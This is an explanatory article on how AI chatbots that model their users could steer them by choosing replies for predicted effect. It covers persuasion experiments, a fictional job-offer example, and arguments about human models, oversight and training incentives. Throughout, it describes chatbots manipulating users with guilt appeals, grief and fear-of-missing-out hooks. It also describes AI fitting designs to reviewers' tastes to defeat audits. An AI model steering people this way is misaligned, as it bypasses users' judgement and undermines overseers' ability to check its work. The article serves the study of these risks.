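# AI models of the user's mind and the risk of manipulation without a long-term goal

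## How choosing words by their predicted effect can steer a person

A chatbot built on a large language model can answer any message in many ways. The possible answers often share the same facts and differ only in which fact comes first, how warm the tone is, or whether the reply ends with a question. These differences still affect how readers feel and what they do next. A system that can predict those effects on a particular person can therefore steer that person by choosing among replies that are ordinary and even true.

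Researchers in AI safety, ethics and law worry that an AI system could steer people by choosing words for their predicted effect, partly because it could do so without lying, making threats or planning beyond the current reply. No such plan is needed because a system whose training rewards the reader's reaction will drift towards whatever produces that reaction. Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is and which part of the process makes it dangerous.

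### The terms

A *user model* is whatever a system represents, explicitly or in its internal states, that lets it predict how a particular person will think, feel or act. It can be a stored note that the user is 34 and recently lost a parent, or information in a neural network's activations that nobody wrote down. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a search for the second kind in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from synthetic conversations. The probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98.

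A later paper, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), weakens that evidence. A classifier that used only the surface wording of the conversations, without a language model, scored 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status, about the same as the probes. The published accuracies therefore don't establish whether the chatbot has a user model. Chatbots can still infer a good deal about people from what they type. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well*, the writer had GPT-4 infer the writer's results on several standard personality tests from chat history alone, and found them accurate.

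*Message selection* means choosing what to say by comparing how several possible messages are predicted to affect the person. An early example is Meta's 2022 program Cicero, which chats with people to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private. According to *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), Cicero predicts what the other players intend and fits its messages to those predictions. It placed first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people.

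*Rational persuasion* is influence that works by giving a person true and relevant reasons to weigh. *Manipulation* is influence that works by some means other than the person's own weighing of reasons, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. Burtell and Woodside write that persuasion by an AI system need not be intentional. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose long conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA convinced him in 2022 that it was sentient. Google did not want him to believe this.

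*Brainwashing* means changing a person's beliefs or values so thoroughly that the result no longer depends on their own judgement. It destroys *mental autonomy*, a person's standing to form and revise beliefs, values and choices through their own thinking. Manipulation at least bypasses this autonomy. The law has tended to take it for granted. Cheong (2024) opens *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* by quoting US Supreme Court Justice Frank Murphy, who wrote in 1942 that "freedom to think is absolute of its own nature" because no government could reach inside the mind. Cheong worries that AI systems put this confidence in doubt.

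The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase, such as a predicted user rating. *User feedback* is users' ratings, continued use and other reactions to a system, when developers use them to train it.

### Message selection step by step

In its plainest form the procedure has three steps.

1. The system produces several candidate replies to the user's last message.
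2. It predicts the person's reaction to each candidate and turns the prediction into a score.
3. It sends the candidate with the highest score.

Engineers call the general technique *best-of-n sampling*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as drawing n replies independently from a language model, ranking them with a reward function, and giving the user the top one. The reward function can measure almost anything, including whether a maths solution is correct. Best-of-n becomes message selection when the score is a prediction about the reader.

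Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried this on real people. British adults rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. For some participants, the researchers added a selector, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At every turn, it scored at least 12 candidate replies and sent the highest-scoring one. With two open-source models, the selector raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points on average. With the smaller model, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9.

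The gain was much smaller with commercial models, about 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would give the selector less to choose from. Among the open-source models, the share of accurate claims also fell by 2.22 points, although the selector scored belief change and neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy.

With sampling, someone could print the 12 candidates and look at the 11 that were rejected. Reinforcement learning moves the comparison into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This changes the model's *policy*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over possible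 completions, meaning the texts that the model might write in response. After training, the preference is part of those probabilities, so the chatbot can write a single reply and send it without producing a list of rejected candidates.

The mathematics makes the kinship between the two methods fairly exact. As Beirami and colleagues set it out, many training methods look for a policy that earns a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy then has a simple form:

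new probability of a reply ∝ old probability of the reply × exp(reward ÷ β)

The model stays close to where it began when β is large, but when β is small, it gives nearly all of the probability to the reply with the highest reward, as if it had compared the candidates and picked that one.

### An invented example: the job offer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. The user would accept with probability 0.50 if the chatbot told them nothing. The chatbot can give one of four replies, all true. The situation and its numbers are fictional.

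| Reply | Predicted thumbs-up | Chance of accepting | Score from a reader with no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a balanced list of considerations | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| R2: the same facts, opening on the fear of regret | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| R3: an appeal to the user's late father | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| R4: advice to ask people who live there | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

A system that selects for the predicted thumbs-up sends R3, which raises the user's chance of accepting from 0.50 to 0.85. The system doesn't aim at acceptance, and it would send the same reply if the developers deleted the acceptance column. The chance rises because the replies that please this user also happen to push towards the move. If the reader with no stake had scored the replies, the system would have sent the balanced list and the chance would have stayed at 0.50. That reader ranks the appeal to the father last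 of the four.

Someone who saw only the replies could not tell this system from one a recruiter built to maximise acceptances, because both would send R3.

The user model matters only for R3, which a chatbot could not write without information about the father. Without that information, the chatbot would send R2, the most likely of the other three replies to get a thumbs-up, and acceptance would rise to 0.70. On these numbers, general knowledge of how people respond to the thought of regret accounts for 20 points of the 35-percentage-point rise in acceptance, and the personal fact accounts for the other 15.

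Reinforcement learning gives a softer version of the same result. If the untrained model sends each of the four replies equally often, acceptance averages about 0.64. With the predicted thumbs-up as the reward and β set at 0.1, the formula above gives a trained model that sends R3 about 64 percent of the time, R2 24 percent, R1 9 percent and R4 3 percent, and acceptance averages 0.77. The trained chatbot tends to bring up fathers, though it never compares replies while it talks to the user.

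The appeal to the father is troubling because it greatly changes how likely the user is to accept the job while telling them very little about it. A large shift is not a problem in itself. If one of the replies had truthfully mentioned that the employer was close to bankruptcy, the probability of acceptance might have dropped to 0.05, and few people would object.

Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) describes research on real chatbots that use "guilt appeals" and "fear-of-missing-out hooks" to keep people talking when they try to say goodbye. The guilt appeals resemble R3 and the hooks resemble R2, though the stakes are a few more minutes of chat rather than someone's career.

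Developers also train chatbots on users' predicted reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a reply, and they do so for roughly one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart from the conversation and the reply. They then repeatedly sampled four replies from the chatbot and trained it on the one with the best score, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline.

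People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot also began to say "bye" about four times as often as before, sometimes to users who had shown no sign of leaving. It asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta did not intend to shorten conversations, just as the fictional developers did not intend to move people to another city. In both cases, the training signal happened to correlate with another outcome, and training increased both.

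### How the choices add up

People return to the same chatbot for months, and it chooses its words anew in every reply, so slanted answers could add up even if a single one about a job has little effect.

These choices can be counted in bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines the amount of selection behind an outcome as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of getting an equally good outcome by chance. If one reply in four would do as well as the one chosen, the selection is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Picking one of four replies is therefore at most 2 bits of selection, and twenty such picks in a row are at most 40 bits, enough to single out one of 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences.

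Checking the replies one at a time may miss their combined effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that, for systems that can only answer questions, a list of individually safe answers can still yield dangerous combinations.

A system can steer a person more precisely if it also observes how they react to each message. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) uses the term "AI Manipulation Problem" for a cycle in which a system influences one user, detects the reaction and adjusts its tactics. For example, if a car buyer loses interest when the conversation turns to the sound system, the AI changes the subject in its next sentence. Each round improves the system's model of the user, which it uses to choose what to say in the next round.

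Forty bits is an upper limit, however, and real selection will usually fall well below it. Four near-identical paraphrases offer hardly any choice. Even when the four candidates are quite different, the system can only pick from the ones it drew, and the best of four random replies is rarely the best reply the model could have written. Beirami and colleagues give an upper bound on how far best-of-n moves a model from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The bound is log n − (n−1)/n, which for four candidates is about 0.92 bits per reply, or about 18 bits over twenty replies.

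The bits measure how narrowly the system picked its words, not how much it controls the person. Carefully picked words can have no effect. A system that chose the balanced list over the advice to ask around would have made a real selection, but the user's chance of accepting would be 0.50 either way. Choosing the appeal to the father takes 2 bits of selection. Compared with a random pick from the four replies, it raises the chance of acceptance from 0.64 to 0.85, a change of only about 0.16 bits in the user's decision by the same measure of divergence. Successive choices can also cancel out. A system that selects for thumbs-up may please the user on Monday by praising the new city and on Thursday by praising the old one.

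A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay raised what is probably the deeper difficulty, which is that intelligence helps more in some games than in others. It doesn't help at all in fair roulette, helps a little in blackjack, and helps a great deal in chess. We can learn which of these games a person making up their mind resembles only through experiments on people, not by counting bits.

### What it could mean to hack a human

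The job offer concerns a single decision, and the fears in this debate often reach further. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separated them in a short post of 2017, *Hacking humans*. Talk of an AI "hacking" a human, he wrote, can mean three different things:

- The AI gets the person to do a specific action, by convincing, tricking or forcing them.
- The AI changes the person's values, so that they come to prefer different outcomes.
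- The AI overwhelms the person's independence altogether and turns them into a weak extension of itself.

Sending R3 gets the user to act. If a year of such replies left the user caring more about career and less about living near family, the system would have changed their values. If the user could no longer settle a question this big without the chatbot, and took its answer as their own, they would have lost their independence. Armstrong separated these three effects because a safeguard can work against one and fail against another. He was considering a scheme that uses human judges to get truthful information from an AI. He thought that, with reasonable precautions, the scheme could still work if the AI changed the judges' actions or values, but not if it had taken away their independence.

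In the discussion under the post, he explained why an AI might differ from a persuasive person. People judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. A quiet, rational twenty-minute chat is fine, a speech to a large mob is dubious, and keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message is brainwashing. An AI might get the results of the dubious methods while using only the acceptable ones. This is more plausible now than it was in 2017. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, the most effective was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. The AI persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the same strategy.

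Others in the thread were not convinced. One asked whether effectiveness is what makes brainwashing wrong, or whether Armstrong was trying to protect a principle about human agency that he had not defined. Another doubted that AI was special, since being a computer does not make something charismatic. The thread also included a more formal test: if an AI can convince anyone of any belief under certain conditions, then conversation under those conditions is unlikely to lead people to the truth.

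Much of the later debate divides along similar lines, into four views about the danger. The first is that a detailed model of a person is dangerous in itself, because anyone who can predict a person's reactions closely enough already has the means to control them. The second is that the danger comes from what training rewards, because a system uses its knowledge of a person against them only when it scores higher for producing certain reactions in them. The third is that the kind of influence is what makes it wrong, so bypassing someone's judgement is objectionable even when the effect is small and nobody intended it. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that people are hard to steer and the danger is mostly imagined.

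## The view that a detailed model of a person is itself the danger

People who hold the first of the four views think a detailed model of a user is a risk even when nobody is using it to manipulate them, much as a spare key to someone's house is a risk even while it hangs unused. In both cases, the person's safety depends on the intentions of whoever holds it and on nobody stealing it. Proponents think a well-chosen training objective offers little protection once a system has the means to control someone, so they would rather limit what it knows about minds.

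### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky proposed the strictest form of this limit. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, describes an AI whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

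Such an AI would have only a crude model of its programmers, so it would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It would also be less likely to commit "mindcrime", the mistreatment of a simulated person detailed enough to be conscious. It could still be extremely good with materials and machines, and Yudkowsky thought this might be enough to change the world's prospects.

He sketched two ways to build one. In the first, the AI monitors its own reasoning and, when a problem threatens to become a problem about minds, hands it to an approved type of model. This design needs a class of human models that are certainly not conscious, and a reliable way to detect every time the AI is trying to model a human. The second requirement is very demanding because it also covers anything that people partly affect. For example, an AI that forecasts electricity demand on the night of a football final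 is modelling millions of people who put the kettle on at half-time. The restriction must also survive if the AI rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky allows a possible exception for the programmers, whose intentions the AI has to understand to some degree, though not well enough to manipulate them.

He calls a ban on thinking about some topic an *epistemic exclusion*. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses a ban on a different topic, hostile superintelligences far away in the universe. It accepts that the ban is logically possible but treats it as less practical than making the AI hard to exploit.

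In the second design, the AI runs a known algorithm and cannot improve itself. Its designers deliberately limit its abilities, and human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may model it. The monitors could, for example, never approve the psychology of programmers. The weak point is the monitors' workload. If the AI tries to start modelling a new aspect of humans every second, someone has to check every case.

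Yudkowsky conceded that the restriction is severe. An AI that cannot study minds would be little help in working out what people value, and its builders would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented under the Arbital article that the idea could wait until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about. He doubted that anyone would accept such a massive loss of usefulness for safety unless the world became very well coordinated and every other reasonable approach had failed. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a flaw would suggest something deeply wrong that would cause trouble anyway.

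Christiano's second point is less convincing for a system like the chatbot in the job example. That chatbot sends the reply it predicts will get the best reaction. It has no hidden malfunction, and it would do little harm if it could not predict reactions. Christiano could answer that its objective is deeply wrong, but then he would be arguing for the second view.

### Auditing a system that has studied the auditor

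In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a different reason for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use the term "human model" broadly, to include, for example, a machine-learning model that predicts whether a person would approve of an outcome. People's approval, given with limited time and information, can differ from what they would want if they thought it through.

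Suppose a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers first test the AI on data from imaginary cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs, with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the city's decision to go ahead should depend on whether the AI has a model of humans. If it models only transit, a design that looks good is probably good, since the AI had no way to aim at looking good. If it also models what reviewers like, the design may look good because it was fitted to their preferences, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one.

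As a made-up example, suppose that 20 percent of the designs the AI might propose are good, and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, perhaps 10 percent of the bad designs also get through, and an approved design has a 69 percent chance of being good. If the AI has learned the reviewers' tastes and 80 percent of its bad designs get through, that chance is 22 percent. This is barely above the 20 percent chance before review, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing by looking.

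Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, compares it to losing the test set, the data that engineers hold back during training for an unbiased check of the result. A user's thumbs-up isn't an independent check either, because it comes from the person whose reactions the chatbot has learned to predict. It is therefore weak evidence that the appeal to the late father was good advice.

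Removing the human model would not make the audit fully reliable. Engineers who reject a flawed design will change the system and run it again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only once per round of debugging, while a system with a human model can constantly search for ways to win approval.

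The transit example also favours an AI without human models, because anyone can measure travel times and breakdowns without consulting a model of human judgement. There is no similar measure for whether someone should leave their family for a job, so such an AI might plan a railway well but have nothing useful to tell the person in the job example.

### Bugs, and what "close to manipulation" means

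They also argue that developers will probably make some programming errors in the first very capable AI systems, and that these errors can have worse results if the AI knows a lot about people. A bug that reverses the sign of an objective about solving puzzles makes the AI fail at puzzles, but the same bug in an objective that refers to what people want makes the AI pursue what they don't want.

When OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also flipped the penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. Nobody was harmed, but the episode shows how the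 information that should have kept the model decent instead trained it to write explicit text once the sign was wrong.

Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They use "design space" to mean the range of systems that engineers might build, arranged by similarity. A psychological model good enough to serve people well also includes the mistakes they make and the things they overlook, so a small departure from the intended design could produce a system that exploits these weaknesses.

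Closeness in this sense is not obviously dangerous. A police department might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will never be solved, so that detectives can focus on the others. Those predictions would be useful to a careful criminal, but nobody worries that the model itself is close to committing an unsolvable crime.

Two years later, Garrabrant gave a better account of the idea in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He explained that he was mainly thinking of how hard it is for an overseer to tell why an AI is modelling people. With twenty years of serious work, he said, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models its overseers to manipulate them from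 one that models them for legitimate reasons. A ban on all human modelling would draw the line where people have some chance of checking whether an AI has crossed it.

The police example doesn't count against this version, because anyone can see what a small statistical model does. This version also explains why somemight want to ban a model before anyone has misused it. But the ban would also rule out a great deal of harmless modelling, so its appeal depends on how well researchers will be able to inspect how AI systems work internally. Shah was far more optimistic about that than Garrabrant.

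### How much a useful system has to know

Shah had objected to the 2019 post soon after it came out. He did not dispute its reasoning, but he thought that a system without human models would be too limited for anyone to want. Shah measured information about what people want in bits, as Yudkowsky did with optimization, with more bits narrowing the range of ways an AI could behave. A general instruction such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. He argued that people want very specific behaviour from AI, which takes many more, and that a system that has received and understood that information has a human model, whether or not anyone meant to build one. He illustrated the difference with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

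He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that systems built without human models would be much less useful, so people would turn to other techniques. Research on avoiding such models would therefore help mainly in unusual futures, such as one with very strong global coordination or one in which a single developer is so far ahead that it can accept a weaker product.

Kumar and Garrabrant had anticipated part of this. They wrote that even a task that seems independent of people contains some information about them, since a transit system exists to move people around and a puzzle reflects whoever designed it. They asked for more research on systems without human models and did not claim to have settled the matter.

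Shah's argument seems right about a total ban, but it is weaker against a partial one, because knowing what a person wants is different from knowing what would make them give in. A travel assistant needs information about a customer's dislike of early flights, but not about their tendency to agree to almost anything when they feel guilty. A system that learns the first kind of information will often pick up some of the second, though it could still be useful without much of it.

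### What oversight loses without human models

In the 2021 conversation, Shah argued that the amount of human modelling depends mostly on what people ask an AI to do, with physics requiring little and sales a lot. Garrabrant replied that the method of supervision matters as well. If people grade only the AI's answers to physics questions, the grades need not contain much information about people. If they also grade how the AI reached those answers, they show it how humans think and what they find convincing.

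Shah accepted this point, which he said he had not appreciated at the start. He guessed that grading the reasoning would multiply the information about people in a physics system by about ten, a figure he said he had made up. In sales or marketing, where the task already involves a lot of information about people, he guessed it would add perhaps one percent.

Overseers could reduce the risk of manipulation by no longer grading the AI's reasoning. But without human guidance on how to think, the AI would have to discover good reasoning through a long process of trial and error, which Garrabrant compared to evolution. There would then be a greater risk that it develops an alien way of thinking that its overseers cannot understand at all.

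They disagreed about how to handle this trade-off. Garrabrant wanted research on both kinds of risk, because neither path looked safe to him and few people were working on AI without human models. Shah judged the path with oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also worried about a science-only AI growing more capable. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, start to learn about the people who control those resources, and quickly become good at handling humans without ever having learned to help them.

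### Privacy as a limit on detail

A more moderate proposal permits models of people but restricts how detailed they may be. The intuition behind it is that asking somebody for a favour is fine, but using a complete model of their mind to find the exact phrasing that will make them agree seems to cross a line, even if an honest friend might have used the same words. On this account, a model that is too detailed violates a person's autonomy because anyone who has it can control what the person does. This would also explain part of why people value privacy.

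People normally protect their privacy by choosing whom to meet and what to show them. A very capable AI could weaken that protection in two ways. It might infer intimate things from harmless remarks, as advertisers already do to some extent with purchase records. It might also study a few people so closely that it learns how human minds work in general, and then use that knowledge on other people, who would not be protected even if they had never spoken to it.

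A restricted system could use a crude model of humans for most purposes, perhaps one that covers only the physical conditions that keep a person healthy. It could use a more detailed model for a set task, such as finding out what is causing a particular patient's depression, but would have to use the crude one for everything else, including its own planning. This approach depends on being able to locate the models inside the AI and on the AI being honest about them, so it has the same detection problem as the genie.

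A crude model of the user might even make an imperfect AI behave better. An AI with full knowledge of the user's brain might respond to a request by working out that the surest way to make the user feel satisfied is to stimulate certain neurons with an electrode. An AI with less knowledge of brains is more likely to just do what the user asked.

There are good objections to this view. People in villages and forager societies have lived with far less privacy than city dwellers expect, and many Christians are happy to believe in a God who knows them completely. Modern levels of privacy may even add to loneliness. Many people who leave villages say they left because everyone knew them, but they are a biased sample, and their neighbours' judgement may have driven them out, whereas an AI need not judge. However, neighbours who know all about someone's affairs may still understand them quite badly.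 A villager can also watch the neighbours back, while a chatbot's users know almost nothing about how it will respond to them. Village life is therefore weak evidence about a system that predicts people far better than they can predict it.

Doctors are a harder case. Someone whose addiction is ruining their life may ask a doctor or an AI for help changing their behaviour. The helper needs to understand them in detail and will deliberately change what they do. Most people would call this treatment, because the patient asked for it and knows what is going on. It would become manipulation if the helper added a hidden purpose of its own. The wrong therefore lies in concealment and lack of consent, and there can be nothing wrong with having a detailed model of someone.

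Most of this is already conceded in the depression example, where a detailed model is acceptable when the purpose is treatment. But consent doesn't justify every case, because a patient who agrees to let a system study them cannot agree on behalf of the strangers whom the system will understand better as a result.

### Language models trained on human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that developers could make an AI less likely to model humans by choosing different training data. An AI trained in a virtual world would probably know much less about people than one trained on text and video that people had made. Chatbot developers used human-made data. A language model learns to predict the next words in text that includes love letters, sales pitches, quarrels and advice columns. To predict these well, it has to learn a good deal about how people feel and respond.

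Building AI without a model of people is still realistic for narrow systems, though no longer for general-purpose chatbots. Programs have learned to play Go entirely by playing against themselves, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without needing any information about its users. Despite his doubts, Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

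Developers could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports some success with a narrow subject. Models trained on data filtered to remove text about biological threats lacked that knowledge and were hard to tamper with. Filtering works less well against general bad behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, possibly because resisting harmful behaviour requires some knowledge of it. Knowledge of how people react is much more like general bad behaviour than like a narrow subject, because it is spread through nearly everything humans write, and a chatbot without it might miss signs that a user was in distress.

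### Limits on memory, inference and use

The first view survives only as a set of limits on what a system may know about a particular user. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 restrict what the system stores, what it infers, and what it does with the result.

Storage is the easiest to limit, because a chatbot's memory is often text that a person can read and delete. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require developers to let users inspect and edit an agent's memory, including the traits it has inferred, and forbid them from burying the controls in a settings menu. In *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a design for a companion agent, each stored item has a source and a defined scope. The designers want users to be able to contest them, partly because a hidden inference "can feel like manipulation" when it comes from something that seems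 like a friend.

Existing products give users less control than this. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, finds the controls inadequate where memory is on by default and holds more than users can see. It recommends a password or PIN for riskier categories and suggests that highly sensitive memories could stay on local devices. Deployed memory systems also tend to keep old entries. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) followed this tendency when it tested memories that included personality traits and predictions, instructing the models to keep old entries unless the user contradicted them.

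Even a perfect memory page would not cover what the company running the chatbot does with the user's data, including training on it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) sets that question aside and deals with unwanted personalisation and with friends who get into a user's account. Deleting a stored memory also does not remove what a model has already learned in training from millions of other conversations.

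*ComBodied Agents* (2026) goes further and asks for separate consent to what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and do. It would also keep facts the user stated separate from guesses the model made. A system can label the guesses it writes down, but it may make others in its internal activations without recording them. Enforcing a limit on those guesses would require the genie's reliable way to tell when a system is modelling a human. Researchers do train probes to read users' demographic attributes from internal states, as in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). But a real test needs conversations whose wording doesn't already reveal the attribute, as *How High Is 0.6?* points out about earlier probes.

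Limits on how these models are used address the worry most directly. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) warns that long-term profiles could serve "targeted behavioral manipulation" and says users should govern them. A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) requires organisations to prevent personalisation that exploits users' vulnerabilities, but leaves each organisation to define where legitimate influence ends. Applying the rule therefore requires a distinction that Garrabrant thought overseers could not make.

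The job example shows roughly what memory limits could achieve. Deleting the fact about the father would be easy for the developer and would remove the smaller part of the push towards the move. To remove the rest by the same method, the developer would have to make the chatbot forget that people fear regret. Deletion also makes the chatbot less helpful to the user. People often disclose sensitive things when they want help, and a chatbot that has forgotten the father's death cannot offer much comfort on its anniversary.

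Some researchers would use a richer model of the user to protect them. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a chatbot that tracks the state of its relationship with the user, scores candidate replies for autonomy support, supportiveness, and the risks of dependency and coercion, and uses those scores to choose a reply. The researchers report that this can make replies better at preserving autonomy, but their evidence comes from evaluators they trained themselves, so it doesn't yet show much about the effects on real users over months. If the result holds up, a system with a detailed model of a person can be safer for them than one without it, provided it selects replies for the right qualities. Someone who thinks the model itself is the danger would reply that it still exists, and that a developer could quickly change how replies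 are scored.

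## The view that the danger lies in what training rewards

People who hold the second view think a chatbot's model of its user does no harm until training rewards the chatbot for the reactions that model helps it produce. Similarly, most people have a sister or an old friend who knows exactly what to say to make them give in, but they seldom worry about it because that person has nothing to gain from doing so. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction, arguing that influence over a person can become one of a learning system's goals only if the system has both the ability and a motive. Limits on memory and inference reduce the ability. The second view is about the motive, which comes from the training objective.

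The job example fits this view well. The chatbot had information about the late father whichever score it used, but mentioned him only when the score was the user's predicted thumbs-up.

### How a rating rewards changing the person

A system has an *influence incentive* when it scores higher by changing the person's state of mind. An ordinary rating is enough to create one, and a little notation shows why. Call the person's state of mind s, meaning whatever they believe, feel and want at that moment. They read a message m, which moves them into a new state s', and then they give a rating r:

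s' = f(s, m)

r = g(s', m)

The function f describes how reading the message changes this person, and g describes how they rate it. The message affects the rating directly, because people notice whether a reply is accurate and well written. It also affects the rating through s', because reading the message changes the person's state before they rate it.

To measure the two effects separately, compare m with a plainer message m₀, which would have left the person in the state s'₀:

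change in rating = [g(s'₀, m) − g(s'₀, m₀)] + [g(s', m) − g(s'₀, m)]

The first bracket measures how much higher the person would rate the new message if their state stayed the same. The second measures how much their rating of a fixed message rises because the message has changed them.

In the job example, the balanced list has a 0.60 chance of a thumbs-up and the appeal to the father has a 0.80 chance. Suppose the balanced list would leave the user calm, and in that state they would find the appeal slightly presumptuous and give it a thumbs-up with probability 0.55. The direct part of the difference is then 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, and the part that runs through the user's state is 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25. Training on thumbs-up favours the appeal by 0.20, although this user would judge it the worse reply when calm.

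Nothing in this calculation refers to the future. People can only rate a message after reading it, so s' is already in place when they rate it. The second bracket therefore remains even if training counts only this rating.

The incentive to manipulate requires two causal links, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out for a feed that maximises clicks. The content must change the user's opinions, and those opinions must affect the score. Designers can do little about the first link, because what people read does change them, so proposals for safer objectives mostly try to remove the second.

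Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a general version of this for systems that make a single decision. An incentive to control a variable can exist only if a chain of cause and effect runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to the score. In the job example, the user's stirred-up feelings about their father are on the chain, but their decision to take the job is a side effect, because nobody scores it. An engineer who looked only for incentives could overlook the outcome that matters most to the user. Removing an incentive also doesn't necessarily prevent side effects. In a simulated content feed in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, because an accurate feed keeps showing people the same topics.

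The derivation has two further limits. First, it doesn't show how large the effects are. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and if reading hardly changes people, the second bracket is close to zero. Second, much of the influence that passes through s' is good. A student who finally understands compound interest rates the explanation highly because it changed their state of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build tutors and therapy chatbots. However, a thumbs-up gives the model the same reward whether the response helped the user understand something or flattered them.

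### What a longer horizon adds

*Myopic training* rewards each reply only for its immediate result. *MONA* (2025), a method for training AI agents, uses this idea to stop them from learning sequences of actions that earn reward in ways nobody intended. A *long-term goal* is an outcome beyond the current reply or conversation that a system acts to bring about. Myopic training gives a system no reward for pursuing such goals, but it may not remove the incentive to influence people.

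Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI system that acts only once can still have an incentive to change a user's mind. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but he would become a believer if the system showed him some. He values being shown one at −100 before his conversion and at +100 afterwards. If the score depends on his original state of mind, the system loses 100 points by converting him, so it leaves him alone. If the score depends on his state of mind afterwards, the system gains 100 points by converting him, so it does. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles the second case, because raters compare replies after reading them.

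A longer horizon adds a reason to shape the person now so that later ratings are higher. Suppose Bob scores each step as he sees it at the time, starting from his original dislike. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points and each later one earns 100, so the system comes out ahead from the third step. More generally, if influencing someone costs c in today's rating and raises each later rating by d, it pays over H replies when

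(H − 1) × d > c

If influencing the user first lowers reward by 0.10 and then raises it by 0.01 per reply, it produces a net gain from the twelfth reply. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified setting with two possible states of mind, where a change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average reward is higher after the change, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. Longer horizons also allow influence that takes many steps.

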